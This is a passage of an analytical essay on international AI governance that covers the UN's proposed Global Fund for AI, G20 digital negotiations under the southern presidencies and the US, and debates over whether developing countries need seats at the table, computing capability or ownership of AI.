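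This is probably the most achievable of the proposed plans, partly because it does not need American or Chinese consent. But it would help Brazil or Kenya more than Chad, because a country needs a regulator and some AI companies to benefit much from compatible rules. Chatham House also worries that the next Secretary-General could neglect the dialogue, even though only the General Assembly can abolish it.

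The next meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, may be more consequential because governments will have something to negotiate. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and from Saint Kitts and Nevis, a country of about 50,000 people, have to hold consultations at which governments try to agree on priorities for international AI governance. The results will feed into a review of the Compact at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue. Attendance in Geneva did not settle the complaint about influence. At the end of September 2026, developing nations were again calling for a greater role in shaping the rules, according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dunya News.

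### The proposed fund

In July 2025, UN Secretary-General Guterres delivered the financing report that the Compact had asked for, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966). It sorts countries into five tiers, from those with unreliable power and internet connections, very few experts and usually no AI strategy to those that train their own large models. A Global Fund for AI would begin with the bottom tier and help a group of countries reach the next one within two to four years by paying for a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, compared with 59% of all member states.

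Guterres linked the money to having a say in international talks on AI rules and standards, arguing that countries with some technical ability of their own can take a meaningful part in them. He also suggested including representatives of recipient countries on the fund's steering committee, alongside donors and UN agencies. This would give poorer countries some influence over spending, which none of the other recommendations offers.

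Guterres proposed an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. Spread evenly over the 92 states that the UN classes as vulnerable (least developed, landlocked developing and small island developing states), that is about $11 million to $33 million each. That amount could pay for training and modest shared computing, but nothing close to a frontier model.

All contributions would be voluntary. Governments and foundations would give most of the money, and large technology platforms might donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. To raise $1 billion this way, the platforms would need between $2 trillion and $10 trillion of such transactions. Guterres pointed to a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. That precedent is imperfect because governments such as France's made the charge compulsory.

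Other funds have been announced, including a $60 billion AI fund that an African summit resolved to set up in early 2025. But Guterres warned that several recent announcements had no clear source of funding. He noted that even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing from the recent schemes.

Guterres repeated his call for the fund in New Delhi in February 2026, in a speech on the United Nations website. He gave a target of $3 billion, which he put at less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. In July the South Centre was still asking governments to establish the fund, and by early December nobody appears to have publicly pledged money to it. The capacity-building network has made more progress. Guterres said in New Delhi that member states had responded to his call to form one. Money for similar purposes may also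 come from other sources. Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, reported in October that the African Development Bank and the UN's development agency were starting a separate initiative in five countries.

Timcke had doubted from the start that the advisory body's plan would redistribute much. Drawing on the philosophers Thomas Nagel and G.A. Cohen, he asked where a fair AI settlement lies between sacrifices too small for the rich to reasonably refuse and sacrifices too large for the poor to reasonably demand. He found no concerted effort in the 2024 report to direct investment to the Global South. That was a little harsh, since the report proposed a fund, but two years without money have made his criticism look more accurate. A one-off $3 billion, shared among rich governments and technology companies, is surely close to the kind of sacrifice that the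 rich cannot reasonably refuse. He also argued that shared commitments are unlikely to settle who controls data centres and whose laws apply to them, and the mandates of the panel and the dialogue give them no power over either question.

### ODI Global and the Summit of the Future

ODI Global does not appear to have published an assessment of the advisory body's report, the Compact or the two new UN bodies. It did cover the Summit of the Future in episode 55 of *Think Change*, *The Summit of the Future* (1 October 2024), but the episode's advertised subject was how to build peaceful societies in a time of conflict, hunger and displacement. ODI Global recommended the episode again in June 2026 as further reading on peacebuilding.

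The scientific panel comes closest to the diverse expert panel ODI Global wanted in its 2023 comment, since the UN's selection rules require regional balance. The comment also raised multilateralism and inequality between countries. There are now two new multilateral AI institutions, but neither has its own budget and both are subject to review within about a year. The fund, the most direct remedy for inequality between countries, is still a proposal.

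ODI Global had worried that excluded countries would refuse to support international AI governance, but at the UN, where no country was excluded, the strongest refusal came from the United States.

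## The G20 and the argument that representation is not enough

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. It has no permanent secretariat, so the country that holds the yearly presidency sets the agenda and drafts the texts. Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa held the presidency in succession from 2022 to 2025, which gave these countries of the Global South more influence than membership alone. When the presidency passed to the United States, ODI Global published an essay about those four years by Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami, the director and deputy director of IT for Change, an Indian organisation that works on technology and social justice. The views in it are their own. According to IT for Change, Gurumurthy also co-led work on regulating emerging technologies in the G20's official think-tank group in 2025.

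### Gurumurthy and Chami on who owns AI

In IT for Change's *Breaking Point or Turning Point?*, Gurumurthy and Chami examine the G20's outcome documents from Indonesia's summit to South Africa's. They trace how the G20's vision of digital transformation changed and which priorities it set for international cooperation on digital governance. They identify gains for developing countries, then discuss what remains to be done and pragmatic ways forward for the South. IT for Change saw early signs that the American G20 presidency would narrow the development agenda to one driven by private-sector interests and weaker protections.

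Their central claim is that most demands for better AI governance leave out a historical analysis that leads to an agenda for "political-economic justice". They call privacy, data protection, transparency and accountability "non-negotiable", but think these demands are not enough without that analysis.

Suppose a hospital in Nairobi lets a foreign company train a diagnostic model on its scans. The company protects privacy by removing patients' names and obtaining their consent. It meets transparency requirements by publishing the model's error rates, and accountability requirements by compensating anyone the model misdiagnoses. These safeguards all work, but the company still owns the model, runs it on servers abroad and charges the hospital a yearly fee for a product that the hospital's scans made possible, so most of the money leaves Kenya. To change that, Kenya would need a share in the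 model, its own computing power or a better price for its data.

Two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, made demands of this kind at the UN dialogue in Geneva, according to CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance*. They asked for investment in publicly available computing and for "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate negotiations that gives all countries duties but richer countries heavier ones. They also wanted developing countries to participate more in decisions.

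Gurumurthy and Chami's argument differs from ODI Global's 2023 case for inclusion, which rests on seats in international forums. A seat gives a government some influence over future rules, whereas Gurumurthy and Chami are concerned with property and income that existing rules already protect. A forum could include every country and still agree only on privacy and transparency. But both arguments start from the view that a few countries and companies set the terms, and that the gains will go to the powerful unless governments intervene. Both also need international agreements, since a country such as Kenya cannot change the terms of the AI trade alone.

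### What the southern presidencies achieved

| Presidency | Main digital work | How the digital ministers' meeting ended |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2022 | Digital identity and other "enablers" of digital services | Chair's summary |
| India, 2023 | A shared framework for digital public infrastructure | Text agreed by all, except one paragraph |
| Brazil, 2024 | AI for inclusive and sustainable development | Ministers' declaration |
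| South Africa, 2025 | Equitable AI, digital inclusion | Chair's statement |
| United States, 2026 | Innovation, with light regulation | Ministers' statement and principles agreed by all |

The clearest achievement is in digital public infrastructure, such as shared payment systems. Policy Innovation Lab's *Synthesising G20 messages on AI, DPI and digital transformation* describes how Indonesia began exploring the idea and India's presidency produced a common definition, a repository of examples and an alliance for cooperation. South Africa added guidelines on governing these systems and a toolkit that helps governments find gaps in access, according to the Singaporean school of international studies RSIS (2025).

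The G20's discussion of data also changed. According to Policy Innovation Lab's *Evolution of the G20 Digital Agenda* (2026), it at first emphasized letting data flow freely between countries that trust each other's protections. Later presidencies added data for development and the public value of data, and South Africa linked data governance to equitable AI. These later themes are closer to Gurumurthy and Chami's concerns, because a government that sees data as a public asset can reasonably ask what it gets in return.

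These are mostly gains in vocabulary and know-how. Copying a payment system from a repository is useful and costs a ministry little, but a ministry cannot get a data centre this way. The most ambitious statement on AI was a joint declaration on digital infrastructure, AI and data, which India, Brazil and South Africa issued in November 2024. Only several G20 members endorsed it, although the title of The Daily Guardian's *G20 endorses declaration on DPI, AI, data for governance* (2024) credits the whole group.

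### The American refusal in Cape Town

South Africa's G20 digital negotiations show how little a presidency can do when a powerful member objects. *Building camels, not horses* (2025) is a first-hand account by Research ICT Africa, which helped to prepare the text. Delegates met in Cape Town from 22 to 25 September 2025 to negotiate a ministers' declaration line by line. The United States did not attend in person, but said in a virtual statement that it disagreed with much of the draft and recommended issuing it in South Africa's name alone. The other delegations reached agreement. At the ministers' meeting on 29 September, the American representative effectively vetoed the result, and it became a chair's text that commits only South Africa.

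Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building* contrasts this outcome with a binding commitment, but a ministers' declaration would not have been legally binding either. Without one, South Africa lost political weight and wording that later presidencies could have cited as agreed by all.

The veto also did not cause all the losses. The original draft had stronger language on human rights, marginalised communities and representation of the Global South. Research ICT Africa reports that negotiators weakened much of it during the four days when the United States was absent, preferring to reuse wording from earlier presidencies. So even without its main opponent present, a southern chair could not get the other members to accept its more ambitious ideas.

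G20 chairs had failed to secure consensus before. Indonesia's digital minister ended the 2022 meeting with a summary, which he said in a letter published by the G20 (2022) acknowledged the views of "some of the G20 members". Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine that year disrupted agreement across the group. But a member's refusal does not always prevent a declaration. When the US boycotted the leaders' summit in South Africa in November 2025, the other leaders still issued one, which supports safe and trustworthy AI and inclusive data governance, according to ICTD, a research centre on tax and development.

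### The American presidency of 2026

The United States announced three themes for its G20 presidency, according to Stimson Center's *G20 and Global Governance Innovation E-Consultation Synthesis Report* (2026): prosperity through limits on regulation, affordable energy, and new technologies. Carnegie Endowment's *The G20 Agenda Is Shifting from the Global South to America First* (2025) predicted a dramatic change from the previous four years. President Trump also threatened to bar South Africa from the 2026 summit, which shows that a host can put even a full member's seat in doubt. Stimson Center's *G20 2026* called the move a pointless distraction.

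Before G20 technology ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 September 2026, a White House official said Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026). Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance with public trust and safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, whose companies such bodies would have overseen, attended in person.

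The ministers reached consensus the next day. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists the six parts of their statement: policies that favour innovation, technology for prosperity, technical skills, intellectual property, standards, and industrial supply chains. The ministers also adopted the Carolina Principles, under which governments should use existing sector rules where appropriate and make new ones only for novel issues, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

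In their statement, the G20 ministers acknowledge the group's older AI principles and promise to promote access to AI skills so that the benefits spread widely. Skills matter, but a trained engineer in Lagos still has to rent computing power. Gurumurthy and Chami also want ownership questions such as intellectual property on the agenda, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick praised the statement for protecting innovation, which is a different aim from sharing its proceeds.

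In 2025 one member stopped a text that everyone else present had accepted. In 2026 Brazil, India and Indonesia had the same power to refuse and did not use it. One explanation is that refusing would hurt them more, because they depend on American markets, chips and cloud services. That would support Gurumurthy and Chami, since an equal veto is less useful to a dependent country. But governments in the South may also like light regulation, or may have found the principles too bland to fight over. The public record does not show which of these mattered most.

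G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026). Ten days before the summit, a Russian ambassador reported disagreements over some sections of the draft declaration, according to RIA Novosti's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026).

### The Manchester Compact and the US–China talks

Britain takes over the G20 in 2027 and has a different plan. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which humans always keep control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A compact like this could make everyone safer, including people in countries that had no say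 in it. But apart from "beneficial use", which is vague, these are mostly the transparency and accountability measures that Gurumurthy and Chami consider necessary but insufficient. Southern governments could try to trade their support for concessions on computing power or data, and Britain might listen because, as host, it needs consensus.

The US and China, the two leading AI powers, are also discussing AI without other countries. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said some joint guardrails were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed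 to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, though Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no written statement of this agreement.

The two strongest powers can probably set up an incident channel faster than 193 governments can, and other countries would benefit if it prevented a disaster. But those countries have no part in the talks. Those that fear autonomous weapons cannot discuss them in the new UN panel or dialogue either, because military AI is outside both mandates.

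### Seats or capability

In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) make the most direct case against relying on representation. They argue that getting developing countries onto a list of signatories is easy, but that inclusion means being able to evaluate models, regulate what the state buys, build datasets and obtain computing power. The New Delhi declaration fits this view well, since it has many signatures and few commitments.

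They trace the problem to four imbalances. Infrastructure is concentrated in a few places, and so are capital and advanced models. Countries also face pressure to adapt to regulations written elsewhere and have unequal influence in international forums. The $3 billion that the UN secretary-general wants for a global AI fund is about 1% of the $285.9 billion in US private investment in AI in 2025.

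Their count of data centres is misleading. They list over 4,400 in the US, 369 in China and about 260 in all of Africa. Britain and Germany have roughly 500 each, so by this measure China would be closer to Africa than to either of them. Capacity is more informative than the number of buildings. *Who Writes AI’s Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, an opinion article from the South African Institute of International Affairs, puts the US and China together at about 86% of the world's data-centre capacity and Africa at about 1%, a larger gap than the count suggests.

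Cai and Guan do not expect the South to act as a bloc. India, Brazil and the Gulf states can pursue their own rules, most African Union members put development first, and small island states rely heavily on templates from UNESCO or regional organisations. Cai and Guan think countries are more likely to cooperate on particular problems, such as affordable computing or data in local languages. Their proposals include a multilateral financing window, mutual recognition of testing tools, and contract clauses that stop suppliers from locking countries in.

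Gurumurthy and Chami are most concerned with ownership, which a country can lack even when it has capability. SAIIA notes that Malaysia built its national AI programme on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The US government cannot switch off a model that Malaysia has already downloaded, but Malaysia still needs foreign chips to run it. Cai and Guan's emphasis on capability suits China, which supplies such models and hosts the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a body that 29 countries founded in July 2026. But their clauses against lock-in would constrain Chinese suppliers as well as American ones, so it would be unfair to read their report as mere promotion of Chinese models.

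SAIIA's article goes furthest, claiming that only those who own what AI needs will have the authority to write its rules. This is too strong, because the EU owns far less of the industry than the US, yet its rules spread because companies want access to its market. India has some of that leverage, and African countries might gain some by negotiating together. Countries like Mongolia and Malawi don't have the computing hardware or a large enough market to influence the rules on their own.

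The best reply to all these writers is that countries without a voice cannot secure the resources either. Other governments decide who may buy advanced chips, what intellectual property law protects and where development banks lend. A country that is absent from those decisions must accept whatever aid donors offer. Cai and Guan's own proposals also depend on countries having a voice, because governments would have to negotiate a financing window or the mutual recognition of tests. They also list unequal influence in forums as one of their four causes. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly, where developing countries are a majority, adopted a resolution on cooperation in AI capacity-building. Their votes put the subject on the agenda, but the proposed fund still has no money.

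Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, give evidence that both scarce resources and weak institutions are problems. They cite figures showing that only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet and that training a leading model may cost $1 billion by 2027. They also find that a Nigerian AI bill requires risk assessments without sorting risks into levels, and report criticism that a Kenyan bill lacks effective enforcement, weaknesses that more seats in international bodies would not fix.

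The ODI Global paper supports the case for participation by citing critics who worry that European rules will fit badly in countries with different social norms, economies and capacity to enforce them. Countries with little computing power can still have distinct ideas about what the rules should contain. The African Union's 2024 strategy lists environmental damage and risks to African values, including the loss of indigenous knowledge, among its main categories of AI risk, whereas the EU sorts AI systems by how dangerous their uses are. The African Union did not need a frontier model to write that list, but an African regulator would need skilled staff and access to the AI systems to act on it.

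Okolo and Raji describe economic power and power over governance as reinforcing each other, because countries that lead in AI shape the rules, and the rules help them keep their lead. If that is right, poorer countries that try to build capability before asking for a say would end up bargaining later, from a weaker position. A seat won now would help them most if they used it to bargain for specific things, such as cheaper computing or a share in what companies build from their data.
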